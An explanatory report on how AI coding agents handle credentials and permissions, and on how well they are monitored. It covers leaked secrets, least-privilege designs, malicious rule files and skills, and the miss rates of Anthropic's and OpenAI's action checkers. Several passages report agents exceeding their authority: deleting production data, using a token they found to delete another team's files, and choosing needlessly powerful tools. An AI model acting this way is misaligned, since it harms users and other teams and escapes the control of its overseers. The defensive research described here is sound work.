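Some news reports give different numbers. InfoQ's *Claude Code Has Been Leaking Secrets through its "Don't Ask Again" Feature* (2026) reports 1,122 secrets in the local settings files and 1,160 elsewhere, which add up to only 2,282. The 1,160 matches the table (734 plus 426), but 1,122 is the number of local settings files, some of which held several secrets. Those files held 1,379 secrets, which brings the total to 2,539.

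Apiiro found 104,185 public copies of the file, about 1.1% of which contained a secret. The share rises steeply as approvals accumulate. One in ten files larger than 8 kilobytes contained a secret, compared with less than one in 500 files under 500 bytes, according to *Claude Code speichert Passwörter in Freigaben* (Cornelißen, 2026). The security company Lakera had earlier found live credentials in 33 settings files from 428 published software packages, according to *The silent threat of Claude Code (and other AI coding assistants)* (bdtechtalks). That rate is much higher, but the sample is far smaller.

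The totals are best read as counts of probable secrets, because Apiiro, which sells security products, did not try to log in with any of them. Apiiro counted any value that matched a known key format or appeared beside the address of a public server, if an AI reviewer agreed. One company that Apiiro notified confirmed that its key had been live.

Claude Code tries to keep the file private by adding it to a list, stored on the developer's computer, of files that the version-control program Git should ignore. The list isn't copied to other computers with the project, and it has no effect on a file that Git already tracks. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, said the leaks arose when people had "manually created and checked in" the files, according to TechSpot's *Claude Code's "don't ask again" button is leaking passwords and API keys* (2026). Apiiro's data don't fit this explanation well,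 because in 539 of the 1,105 repositories it traced, a commit listing Claude as co-author had changed the file. Developers may have told the agent to commit everything in some of those cases, but the agent still handled the file.

The owner has to replace each exposed credential, because deleting the file leaves the secrets in the project's history and in other people's copies. Automatic scanners don't find every exposed credential. Two popular scanners together missed 215 of the 1,122 files. A scanner can recognize a cloud key by its format, but a database password in the middle of a command may look like any other word.

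Developers had reported the behavior to Anthropic since August 2025, and TechSpot found that the reports had closed automatically after 60 days without activity. After Apiiro's publication, Cherny said the team was considering a built-in secret scan but gave no date.

### Short-lived tokens, scopes and brokers

Three techniques reduce an agent's exposure to long-lived secrets, and each leaves a different part of the problem unsolved.

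A short-lived token stops working after a set time, perhaps 15 minutes. The agent's harness proves its identity to an issuing service, receives a token, and requests another when it expires. Short-lived tokens would have made most of the leaks Apiiro found harmless, since half of the affected repositories had exposed a secret for at least 217 days. They would have done little to protect PocketOS, where the deletion took 9 seconds. The harness also needs a long-lived credential to request new tokens. If that credential is in a file the agent can read, the agent can obtain new tokens for as long as the credential remains valid.

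Scopes limit what a token can do. A scope is a named permission, such as reading files, that a user approves when connecting a program to a service. The Model Context Protocol uses OAuth for this, and the November 2025 version of its authorization specification sets out the following sequence:

1. The harness contacts an MCP server without a token. The server refuses and indicates where to get one, often with the scopes the request needs.
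2. The harness opens a browser window, where the user logs in and consents to those scopes.
3. The harness receives a token made out for that particular server. The server must reject tokens intended for any other.
4. If a later call needs more permission, the server refuses it, and the harness can ask the user to approve a wider scope.

The specification also forbids an MCP server from passing the token it received to another service. This prevents one version of the confused deputy problem, in which a service accepts a request because it carries a token that the user meant for a different service.

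How much the scopes help depends on how narrowly they are defined. A write scope may cover one project or every project in a company. Under the specification, the harness requests all the scopes a server lists if the server doesn't state which ones it needs. Authorization is optional in the protocol, and MCP servers that run on the developer's computer are supposed to take their credentials from the environment instead, which leaves those credentials exposed. Consent also doesn't cover the reason for a request. In the bug-report example, the user may well have approved reading files and posting comments, and those were the only permissions the stranger needed.

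A broker keeps the secret away from the agent. NVIDIA recommends starting an agent's sandbox with few or no credentials and supplying only those the task requires, ideally through a broker that issues short-lived tokens on demand. In a stricter design the agent never receives a usable token at all:

1. The agent sends its request, without the secret, to the broker.
2. The broker checks that the request is going to the right service.
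3. It adds the secret and forwards the request.
4. It returns the service's answer to the agent.

The model never receives the key, so it can't print it, and the harness can't save it in a settings file. The destination check matters because without it, an attacker could have the agent send a request to the attacker's own server, and the broker would deliver the key there. Responses also need care, because if the agent asks a service to create a new token, the response may contain it.

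A broker hides a key from the agent but does not limit what the key can be used to do. If PocketOS had put its domain token behind a broker that added it to every request for Railway, the agent could have deleted the volume without seeing the token. To prevent this, someone would have had to write a rule that made the broker inspect the operation and refuse it. Sharing one key among many agents through a broker also makes them harder to tell apart, because the target system records the same account for all of them. Only the broker's log can show which session sent each request.

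### NIST's work on agent identity

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is working on how organizations should handle these choices. In February 2026 it published a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). It is about how organizations should identify, authenticate and control agents that act with little human supervision, and it proposes a project to adapt existing identity systems to them (Biometric Update, *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*). The NIST center in charge builds example designs from commercially available products, so the project would produce designs that organizations could copy but would not have to follow.

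The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's conference listing *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, which still describes the demonstration project as planned. By June 2026, NIST had published a summary of the comments and opened an online resource hub. NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* says the agency will release further material and review feedback on a rolling basis, without a fixed comment period.

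## Least privilege for coding agents

Whatever identity an agent uses, someone has to decide how much that identity may do. Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder's 1975 paper *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* gives the classic answer, that every program should run with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job" (as quoted in *SkillScope*).

Least privilege is hard to apply to a coding agent because the agent chooses its steps as it works. An agent asked to fix a failing build may only have to edit a test, or the fault may lie in a second repository, and nobody knows which until the agent has read the logs. Surapani and colleagues therefore argue for checking authority at every tool call instead of relying on a broad credential issued at the start.

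The word "least" is also ambiguous, because a task can have several minimal sets of permissions. If an agent can delete a file through either a storage tool or the command line, it needs access to only one of them.

### Five levels of restriction

In the cleanup example, the agent had to edit a configuration file and delete 11 stored artifacts. The team could have restricted the agent at five levels.

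- Which tools the model can see. The harness could offer a file editor, a tool that lists stored objects and a tool that deletes them, and leave out anything for releasing software. This achieves little if the agent also has a shell, because it can then write its own requests to the storage service.
- Whether a call is needed now. Deletion makes sense only once the agent has listed the artifacts, and there is nothing left to delete afterwards. The system could grant the permission for that stretch of the session and then withdraw it.
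- The arguments of the call. The deletion tool could accept only objects that belong to the login service and are older than a certain date. This would have protected the other team's 3 objects.
- The data a call returns. The file reader could blank out the values in the secrets file, so the agent would never receive the deployment token.
- What a sub-agent inherits. Some agents hand parts of a job to other agents. One that only checks which artifacts are still in use has to list and read them, and has no need to delete anything. Surapani and colleagues say that authority should only shrink as one agent passes it to the next, and warn that sub-agents may have separate credentials of their own.

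A restriction at one level can fail because of a gap at another. Limits on the deletion tool's arguments, for instance, are useless if the agent can read the token. *HarnessSecurity-Bench* (Zhu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested six coding harnesses and found that a permitted tool or command sometimes gave agents another way to perform an operation that the settings were meant to prevent.

Least privilege would also have meant giving the cleanup agent's own login permission to delete the 11 artifacts, so the agent would not have needed to look for a token.

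### Removing a permission to see if the task needs it

One way to test whether a task needs a permission is to remove the permission and rerun the task. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) calls this permission-minimality testing and applies it to rule files, its term for a repository's instruction files, where an attacker may have planted commands.

In their running example, a developer asks an agent to rename a function, and the rule file tells the agent to upload an archive to an outside machine first. The test has five steps:

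1. A language model translates the rule file into a list of permissions. The upload needs three: reading the archive, running the transfer program and connecting to the outside machine.
2. The agent does the task in a sandbox that allows all three, plus the ordinary permissions for editing the project.
3. Aletheia restores the project to its original state, removes one permission and has the agent do the task again. The agent still sees the instruction to upload the archive.
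4. Software tests check both results. If the function works both times, and the second sandbox really allowed less than the first, the task didn't need the removed permission.
5. Aletheia repeats steps 3 and 4 for each of the other permissions, always starting again from the full list.

Aletheia flags the rule file as suspicious if even one permission turns out to be unnecessary. The software tests must not come from the rule file, because an attacker could then write tests that pass only if the upload happens.

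Aletheia flagged all 314 malicious rule files from an existing collection and 3 of 85 harmless ones. Testing a harmless file took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average. But every run used the same renaming task and the same model, GPT-5.5, and renaming a function needs so little access that almost any extra request is unnecessary. A harmless file with instructions for publishing a release could fail the same test. Shi and colleagues accept this and say a flag does not prove bad intent.

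SkillScope does something similar to Aletheia, but removes actions instead of permissions. It tests agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that users install to extend an agent. It maps what a skill's instructions and code do, and picks out actions that don't fit the skill's stated purpose. Then it writes user requests that would trigger those actions, and reruns the skill with the actions removed. An action counts as over-privileged if the request did not authorize it, or if the user would still get the requested result without it. One skill that was supposed to graph the user's working sessions also told the agent to send the report to someone on Telegram and to collect the user's command history.

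SkillScope confirmed over-privileged actions in 6,590 of 68,312 usable skills from public marketplaces, or nearly 10%. On 200 hand-labeled skills, its F1 score, which falls with both missed cases and false alarms, was 94.53%. It can also rewrite a skill so that a suspect action runs only when the user's request calls for it. In an evaluation, this reduced over-privileged actions by 88.56%, and the agents could still complete every legitimate task.

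### An example with 12 permissions

Suppose the cleanup agent starts with 12 permissions. It needs seven of them: listing the stored objects, reading the configuration file, editing it, creating a branch, committing, pushing and opening a pull request. Two more are alternative ways to delete the artifacts, one through a storage tool and one through a command-line program. The remaining three are useless for this task: reading the secrets file, releasing a new version and publishing a package.

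Testing every subset of the 12 permissions would take 2^12 = 4,096 runs, or nearly three days at a minute per run. Removing one permission at a time takes 12 runs, plus one with all of them in place, for a total of 13 minutes.

The shortcut can mislead, though. In this example, 5 of the 12 runs succeed, but the team can't safely drop all five permissions tested in those runs. Three are useless. The other two are alternative ways of deleting, and each seemed unnecessary only because the agent still had the other. Without both, the agent can't delete anything. Shi and colleagues give a similar example with two editing tools, and claim only that each permission is unnecessary on its own.

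The team can fix this by making the removals cumulative. If the task succeeds without a permission, the team leaves that permission out of all later runs, and if the task fails, the team restores it. This also takes 12 runs after the first, and it leaves 8 permissions, each of which the agent needs to complete the task. The order of the tests determines which way of deleting the agent keeps, so it makes sense to try removing the more dangerous one first.

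Overlapping permissions cause a different error. If the agent may read the whole project folder, removing its separate permission to read the secrets file has no effect, so a successful run doesn't show that the agent can work without the secrets. Aletheia therefore checks that the second sandbox allows strictly less than the first.

Agents also fail by chance. If an agent finishes the task 90% of the time when it has everything it needs, the probability that it succeeds in all five runs that each take away one removable permission is 0.9^5, or 59%. A failed run is therefore weaker evidence than a successful one, and is worth repeating before concluding that the task needs the permission.

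Each run of the cleanup deletes files, so the team would need a disposable copy of the storage for every run. For a one-off job, that is more trouble than deleting 11 files by hand. The method is better suited to tasks an agent does every night.

### How much excess remains

Agents do use their excess permissions. Yang and colleagues tested eleven models in 544 scenarios, and the worst, the small Qwen3-8B, used a more powerful tool than it needed in 64.9% of cases. Most models erred mainly by taking administrator-level access or skipping a safety check. The least common error was usually extending an action to more people or systems than necessary, which is closest to what happened to the other team's objects.

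Telling agents how powerful each tool is does not reliably stop them from using powerful tools unnecessarily. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues labeled every tool in those scenarios with a privilege cost from 1 to 10. The labels made models try more of the ordinary tools first, but many then used a powerful one anyway. With the labels, DeepSeek-v3.2 used a powerful tool too early in 5.7% of scenarios, down from 18.6%, but it used one at some point in 71.3%, up from 62.9%. The powerful tools were never needed, because every ordinary tool would have worked on the second try.

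Defenses that sit between the agent and its tools are supposed to catch harmful calls. *AJAR* (Sharma, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measured how many they let through. Most evaluations count successful attacks, so a defense looks good whenever the agent doesn't attempt anything harmful. *AJAR* submits the harmful call to the defense anyway and records its decision.

In one of AJAR's 97 tasks, an agent reads a landlord's letter and raises a standing rent payment from 1,100 to 1,200. AJAR checks whether a defense would also have let the agent redirect another payment to a stranger or look up the account balance for no reason. Each needless call has a weight, from 1 for a harmless read to 27 for an irreversible action that involves money or other people. The leakage score is the total weight of the needless calls a defense allows, divided by the total weight of the needless calls it is presented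 with. Suppose a defense is presented with one needless balance check, weighted 1, and one needless payment, weighted 27. It scores 27/28, or 0.96, if it blocks only the check, and 1/28, or 0.04, if it blocks only the payment.

In these results, Claude Sonnet 5 is the model behind each defense. Sharma and colleagues built the first and last rows from the benchmark's answer key as reference points.

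| Defense | Leakage | Needed calls allowed | Change in tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right tools, any arguments | 0.355 | 100% | |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 0.301 | | −3.4 points |
| AC4A | 0.111 | 72% | −35.1 points |
| Progent | 0.103 | 90% | 0.0 points |
| CaMeL | 0.090 | 70% | −21.6 points |
| Permission Assistant | 0.081 | 96% | −11.3 points |
| Right tools, exact arguments | 0.002 | 91% | |

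Limiting an agent to the right tools, without restricting their arguments, leaves more than a third of the weighted harm possible. Also restricting the agent to the exact arguments it needs removes nearly all of that harm, but nobody has a list of the correct arguments for a real task.

The leakage scores of the four research systems are too close to rank. Progent and AC4A leak about the same amount, but task completion fell 35 points with AC4A and did not fall with Progent. Auto mode scores much worse on leakage, partly because it is meant to block only destructive and irreversible actions and those aimed outside the user's environment, which don't include unnecessary reads. The tasks came from banking, travel, office work and team chat, so the figures may not apply to coding.

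Progent revises its policy as the agent works, so it also provides evidence for the second level of restriction, which allows only the calls needed now. When Sharma and colleagues froze the policy at the start of each task, leakage rose from 0.103 to 0.161, and the share of needed calls that the policy allowed hardly changed.

### Separating reading from writing

GitHub Agentic Workflows takes a simpler approach and gives the agent no permission to write at all. The product runs coding agents inside GitHub Actions, the company's service for automatic jobs, to do chores such as sorting bug reports or writing tests. It became generally available on October 28, 2026, according to Rojas (2026), in *GitHub Agentic Workflows open source tool reaches general availability*. By default, everything in an Actions job shares one trust domain, so a misled agent could read login secrets and send them to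 any address, as GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026) explains. Agentic Workflows divides the work up:

1. A maintainer describes the chore in plain language and lists the kinds of change it may produce, such as a new comment. A compiler turns this into an Actions workflow with explicit limits on permissions and network access.
2. The agent runs with read-only permissions. A filter screens untrusted content before the agent sees it, and GitHub keeps the tokens in a proxy, out of the agent's reach.
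3. When the agent wants to change something, it submits a structured request, for example to open an issue with a certain title and text.
4. After the agent has finished, a separate job scans its requests and code changes. GitHub's *Threat Detection* lists what the scan looks for: planted instructions, leaked secrets and malicious code.
5. Another job, which has its own write permissions, applies the requests that pass. GitHub's *Safe Outputs* adds that maintainers can limit each kind of operation.

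As a result, according to GitHub, even a fully compromised agent cannot modify the repository directly. A maintainer who is unsure about a workflow can also run it in a preview mode that shows every proposed change without applying any.

The cleanup would only partly fit this design. The agent could propose the two changed lines as a pull request. But GitHub's *Safe Outputs MCP Gateway Specification* defines the permitted requests as categories of GitHub operation, which don't include deleting objects in cloud storage. The team would have to write its own job for the deletions, with a check that each object belongs to the login service. The agent could then propose 14 deletions, and the job would refuse the 3 that fail the check. The team would be responsible for the quality of that check, because GitHub's protections do not cover custom jobs, as InfoQ's *GitHub Makes Agentic Workflows Generally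 Available with Isolation and Budget Controls* (2026) notes. They also don't cover workflows with direct write permissions.

Because the writes happen at the end, an agent can't create an issue and then use it in its next step. *Chain agentic workflows together*, a guide from the consultancy SSW, recommends splitting such work into several workflows.

The separation prevents bad changes better than it prevents leaks, because a requested comment can still contain confidential data that the scan misses. An owner can also let the agent read other repositories by giving the workflow a GitHub personal access token. Levi reports in *GitLost* that an outsider could obtain data from an organization's private repositories by posting a crafted issue in one of its public ones. Depending on the settings, the last job may also publish content or merge pull requests without waiting for a person.

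### What restriction costs

Tight permissions can get in the way of useful work. Least privilege is supposed to remove only the permissions a task doesn't need, but somebody has to set the limits without knowing exactly what the task needs.

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) measured how restricting permissions affected 12 coding agents on 89 command-line tasks. The agents first worked with administrator rights, an open network and files they could change freely. They then worked under restrictions like those of a large company, with no administrator rights, a short list of reachable addresses, and read-only files outside a small work area. Under these restrictions, every agent's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and the average cost of a task rose by 16.0% to 167.3%. Grok 4.5 had both the smallest drop in success rate and the largest rise in cost.

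Removing administrator rights seems to cause much of the drop in tasks solved. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 71.9% of tasks with no restrictions, 56.6% without administrator rights, and 53.9% with the network and file limits added. Under the same three conditions, Grok 4.5 solved 82.0%, 73.0%, and 74.9%.

These figures probably overstate how much least privilege itself hurts performance. Seven of the 89 tasks require something the strictest policy forbids, which could account for up to 7.9 points of the loss. A policy fitted to each task would have allowed what these tasks need. The agents also discovered each restriction only when a command failed, and most of the extra failures were runs that timed out or ended with a wrong solution. An agent told the restrictions at the start might waste less effort, though the experiment did not test this.

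Zhu and colleagues' results also suggest that narrow restrictions interfere less with agents' work than broad ones. They switched coding harnesses' built-in settings on and off in tasks that contained planted attacks, using the model GLM-5.2 throughout. Cutting off the network reduced successful attacks from 57.1% to 0.8%, but also lowered the agents' task success by 24.5 points. Read-only mode lowered task success by 34.0 points, which is unsurprising because the agents' job is to write code. A list of permitted commands reduced the effects of attacks and lowered task success only slightly, while a list of forbidden commands slightly raised task success.

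### Letting agents borrow permissions

If nobody can predict what a task will need, the agent could start with very few permissions and ask for more. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose a scheme like this, called elastic least privilege. The agent always has a small baseline of permissions. It can temporarily add others from a wider set that its owner has chosen, and these expire automatically. Holding a temporary permission uses up a budget that slowly refills. Some combinations of permissions are forbidden however much budget remains.

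The rate for each permission depends on what it allows. In the paper's example, reading uses 1 unit a minute, writing 3 and administering 9. An agent can hold a permission for at most 60 minutes divided by that number, so 20 minutes for writing. A multiplier raises the rate as the agent approaches a dangerous combination of three things: exposure to untrusted text, access to sensitive data, and a way to send data out or change outside systems. If the agent already has a fraction φ of the combination, the multiplier is 1/(1 − φ), which is 1.5 with one of the three and 3 with two. Once an agent has two, the system refuses to grant the third.

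Suppose an agent that reads public bug reports has to fix a failing build. The reports are untrusted text, so reading the code uses 1.5 × 1 = 1.5 units a minute. Write access to the public repository adds a way to send data out, so reading and writing together use 3 × (1 + 3) = 12 units a minute. If the agent reads for 6 minutes, adds write access for another 6 and then returns both permissions, it uses 93 units, including a small surcharge for asking twice. If it borrows both permissions at the start and holds them for 20 minutes, it uses 240.

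The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has yet shown that agents respond sensibly to such prices. The experiment with labeled tools is only mildly encouraging because the labels weren't tied to a budget.

A more basic weakness is that borrowed permissions, like short-lived tokens, do little against a mistake as fast as the PocketOS deletion. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa concede that their budget restricts exposure rather than harm. They recommend prohibiting irreversible actions outright or requiring separate approval for each use.

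The scheme also works only if the agent has no other source of credentials. Without the deployment token, the cleanup agent would presumably have asked for permission to delete, and the outcome would have depended on how the approver worded the permission. Permission to delete the login service's old artifacts would have protected the other team's files, while permission to delete anything in the storage bucket for 20 minutes would have allowed all 14 deletions.

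## Approval before an action runs

If the harness in the cleanup example had asked the developer to confirm the deletion, the prompt would have shown a delete command containing a name pattern. The developer had just asked the agent to delete old artifacts, so they would probably have clicked yes, and the other team would still have lost its 3 objects.

It helps to keep three things apart here:

- Permission means that the system will accept the action. The deployment token gave permission for all 14 deletions.
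- Approval means that someone let this particular action run. The click would have approved all 14.
- Consent means that the user understood the action's effect and wanted it. The developer consented to 11 deletions.

Consent can also exist without permission, since the agent's own login could not delete even those 11.

When a permission checker approves an action, it is only estimating whether the user would consent. Even a human approval is weak evidence of consent. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115. They warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue instead of a stable preference, and recommend that tools distinguish what an agent is allowed to do from what the user intended. A refusal is also ambiguous, since the user may be rejecting one command or the whole approach.

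Approval prompts often leave out what the user needs to know. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 incident reports and found 31 in which the prompt was uninformative, typically because it showed a command but not what the command would do to the user's files. A request to run a project's setup script looks routine, but a user who approves it approves everything in the script. In 80 of the 290 reports, the user had turned on automatic approval, so no one reviewed the actions before they ran.

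### Approval fatigue

In March 2026 Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. Anthropic said the figure had reached 97% by August, and took this as a sign that many people approve prompts without reading them. People pay less attention to each request as they get more of them, an effect known as approval fatigue.

The 97% approval rate doesn't prove much by itself, because most prompts are for harmless commands that a careful reviewer would also approve. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that OpenAI's automatic reviewer approves around 99% of the requests it receives. Anthropic contrasts the 97% with how users respond to plans, which they reject 39% of the time. People probably do read plans more closely, but rejecting a plan is also the normal way to ask for a different one, so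 many of those rejections may have nothing to do with danger.

Many users avoid the approval prompts. A quarter of Claude Code's interactive sessions started in a mode that skips them, and 62% of users had either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. At OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues found that a sizable minority of Codex users had allowed every command beginning with "python", which lets the agent do nearly anything a program can do.

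Running an agent without any approval is also risky. Willison (2026) quotes OpenAI's Thibault Sottiaux as saying that most of GPT-5.6's unexpected file deletions happened when users gave Codex full access, with neither a sandbox nor automatic review. The model would try to set up a temporary directory by redefining the variable that holds the location of the user's home folder, and then delete the real home folder by mistake.

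Knowing about such incidents doesn't seem to make people more careful. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew of security or privacy incidents, or of concerning practices, approved actions without close review more often than developers who didn't. Perhaps heavy users hear about more incidents. The survey can't show whether this explains the result, but it gives little support to the idea that warnings would fix the problem.

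### The study with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's best evidence on human approval comes from an experiment with 1,053 professional testers, hired through a research vendor, who worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The command never ran, but the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic gave the same commands to auto mode, Claude Code's permission checker.

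The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the checker stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the checker stopped 800 commands the testers allowed, while the testers stopped 6 the checker allowed. The remaining cells can be calculated by subtraction.

| | Checker blocked | Checker allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
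| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that got past the checker. They might have caught more if those had been the only prompts they saw. They blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the checker's rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the natural explanation for the decline, though part of it could be that testers who click quickly also get through more prompts.

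The 13.6% is probably too low for a developer working on something that matters. These testers were paid to get through tasks in code that wasn't theirs, and a bad approval would have had no consequences for them, though knowing they were being evaluated may have made them more careful. The 89% is limited in a different way, because the commands were clearly dangerous and Anthropic gives no false-block rate for the study. A checker that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Still, the gap is so large that I don't think any plausible correction for motivation would close it.

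Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026. The sessions had been flagged by its safety systems and came from accounts that had agreed to share data. A harmful action at the level of production damage that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions with auto mode. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode, perhaps according to how risky the work was, and flagged sessions are not representative of all sessions.

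A system can combine the two by having a checker pass suspicious actions to a person. Yan tested this in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), where participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. In one condition, a model decided which of 18 actions to escalate. It escalated 10, including all 7 that went beyond the assigned task. Yet across the study, according to Salerno and colleagues' summary, people explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions when asked. Even a filter that catches every overreaching action is of little use if the person then approves them. The tasks were everyday errands such as booking an airport ride, so the result may not carry over to developers.

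### How Claude Code's auto mode decides

Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026, and the current version of Claude Code starts interactive terminal sessions in it on every plan. Anthropic's documentation from November 2026 gives the order in which the harness handles an action:

1. The harness compares the action with the user's own rules. A deny rule blocks it, an ask rule brings up a prompt, and an allow rule usually lets it run. Auto mode sets aside allow rules that are broad enough to permit arbitrary code.
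2. File reads, and edits to files in the working folder, mostly go ahead without a check. Exceptions include a list of protected files, such as the harness's own settings.
3. Nearly everything else goes to the checker, a second language model. This includes shell commands, web requests, calls to outside tools and the starting of other agents.
4. If the checker allows the action, it runs. If not, the agent receives a reason and can look for a safer way to continue.
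5. After 3 blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, auto mode pauses and the harness goes back to asking the user.

The checker works in two stages. In the first, it answers only yes or no, with instructions to err toward blocking. Most actions pass, and the rest go to a second stage, where the model gets the same input but reasons before it answers. This reduces computation because the slower stage runs only on flagged actions.

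In the original design, the checker received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic left out the agent's text so that the agent couldn't argue the checker into a bad decision, and left out tool outputs because they can contain planted instructions. If a web page tells the agent to send passwords somewhere, the checker never reads the page, but it can still see that the user didn't ask for that. A separate filter scans tool outputs for planted instructions before the agent reads them, and adds a warning when it finds something suspicious.

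If the agent cancels a job that the user never named, a checker that doesn't see the outputs can't determine whether the agent looked the job up or invented it. When Anthropic included outputs and the agent's text, however, the checker got worse at catching overeager actions. It missed the fewest when given only the tool calls, but it then blocked actions that users had plainly requested. The company has since added some context from safer sources: the project's instruction file and, before a command that could discard unsaved work, the state of the repository.

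The March version had more than twenty block rules in four groups: destroying or leaking data, weakening security, acting on things the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work. The November list is much longer and more specific. It includes production deployments, mass deletion in cloud storage, granting access rights, and deleting a resource that holds data if the agent didn't create it in that session and the user didn't name it. The last rule closely matches the PocketOS deletion, although PocketOS was using a different harness.

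A user can lift many of these blocks by giving permission that names both the action and whatever makes it dangerous. For example, permission to force-push must also name the branch whose history the push would overwrite. The checker also applies limits that the user states in conversation, such as "don't push". A deny rule is more reliable, because the harness doesn't save these stated limits as rules and can lose them when it shortens a long session's history.

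In the cleanup example, auto mode ought to have stopped the deletion because the command was broad, since a pattern delete in cloud storage is on the list. But without the storage listing, the checker couldn't know that 3 of the 14 objects belonged to another team. It would ordinarily have let the agent read the secrets file, too, because that was only a read.

### What Anthropic measured

Anthropic published results for both stages in March 2026, when the checker ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

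| Test set | Error | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 ordinary tool calls by employees | False blocks | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Misses | 6.6% | 17% |
| 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data | Misses | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false blocks, but the checker then misses more than twice as many overeager actions. The 17% miss rate is imprecise because it represents about 9 misses among only 52 overeager actions. The true rate could plausibly be between roughly 9% and 30%.

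In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checker had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented to the action. For example, when a user had said "clean up the PR", the checker treated this as consent to a forced overwrite of the branch's history. Anthropic calls this "approval-shaped evidence" and wrote that it had found no change to the checker's instructions that did more good than harm.

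The usefulness of these rates depends on how often agents attempt something dangerous. If 10 of every 10,000 actions were dangerous, a checker with the March rates would block about 8 of them and let 2 through, but it would also block about 40 harmless actions. Only one block in six would be justified. If every block went straight to the user, the user would soon get used to clicking yes, which is a good reason to let the agent look for another way to do the task first.

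Later figures are better, though they come from different tests. In a two-week pilot, the safety company Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions. In response, Anthropic strengthened the checker, mainly by giving it more context, and its miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7%. On a separate set of attacks Anthropic never had access to, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed and missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. By August, Anthropic had also added sending code or secrets outside the company to the actions the checker should never approve. A user who wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally.

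### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar checker for Codex in April 2026, but it reviews only actions that would cross the limits of Codex's sandbox. When the agent needs to cross them, it asks for approval, and if Auto-review is switched on, a second agent answers instead of the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", because the sandbox's limits don't change.

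Trębacz and colleagues illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720. After 4 of the 7 refusals, the agent found a safer way to continue, and after the other 3 it stopped and asked the user. Manual approval would have interrupted the user 720 times.

Unlike Anthropic's checker, the reviewer receives tool outputs and the agent's visible messages, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also run its own read-only checks, but rarely does. In the cleanup example, it could have noticed that some objects belonged to another team if the storage listing showed who owned them. Reading tool outputs also exposes the reviewer to any instructions an attacker has planted in them.

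After a refusal, Codex tells the agent not to pursue the same result by other means. It ends the agent's turn after 3 refusals in a row, or 10 among the last 50 reviews. A user can overrule a refusal, but only for one retry of that exact action, which the reviewer checks again with the user's approval as context. This is closer to consent than "don't ask again", because the user must select one specific action that the harness has already flagged as risky.

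The reviewer missed 9.7% of synthetic overeager actions and 0.7% of synthetic planted instructions. These results should not be ranked above Anthropic's 17%, which came from real sessions. Trębacz and colleagues say that testers found ways to mislead the reviewer and that it does not guarantee security. It also cannot stop a harmful action that stays inside the sandbox.

Anthropic commissioned a direct comparison of auto mode and Auto-review, in which Trajectory Labs ran 72 scenarios with planted instructions 10 times each. None of the 720 attempts succeeded against any of the three Claude models in auto mode, while 5.83% succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex with Auto-review. Most of this difference comes from the models. Without a checker, the attacks succeeded 0.09% of the time against the Claude models and 19.03% of the time against GPT-5.6 Sol. Auto-review therefore stopped more than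 two thirds of the attacks that would have worked, while auto mode had almost none to stop. OpenAI has released a newer version of Auto-review since the test.

### An independent stress test

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode in April 2026 on deliberately ambiguous requests, with no attacker involved. Its benchmark, AmPermBench, has 128 tasks of four kinds: deleting old branches, canceling jobs, restarting services and removing stored artifacts. The requests vary in how directly they are worded, how many targets they could refer to, and whether the environment is low-risk or high-risk.

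In a typical task, the user asks the agent to cancel "my stale job for ticket 4812". For each task, a fixed rule determines which targets the agent may touch, based on the ticket, the owner and the environment. Similar jobs that belong to other people appear alongside the permitted ones. Ji and colleagues ran Claude Code on every task in an isolated container and compared each action that changed something with the list of permitted targets.

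The agent attempted 253 such actions, of which 142 were out of scope. Auto mode let 115 of those 142 run, a miss rate of 81.0%. It also blocked 22 of the 111 acceptable actions. The agent completed 32.8% of tasks safely with auto mode, only slightly more than the 29.7% it completed safely with no checks.

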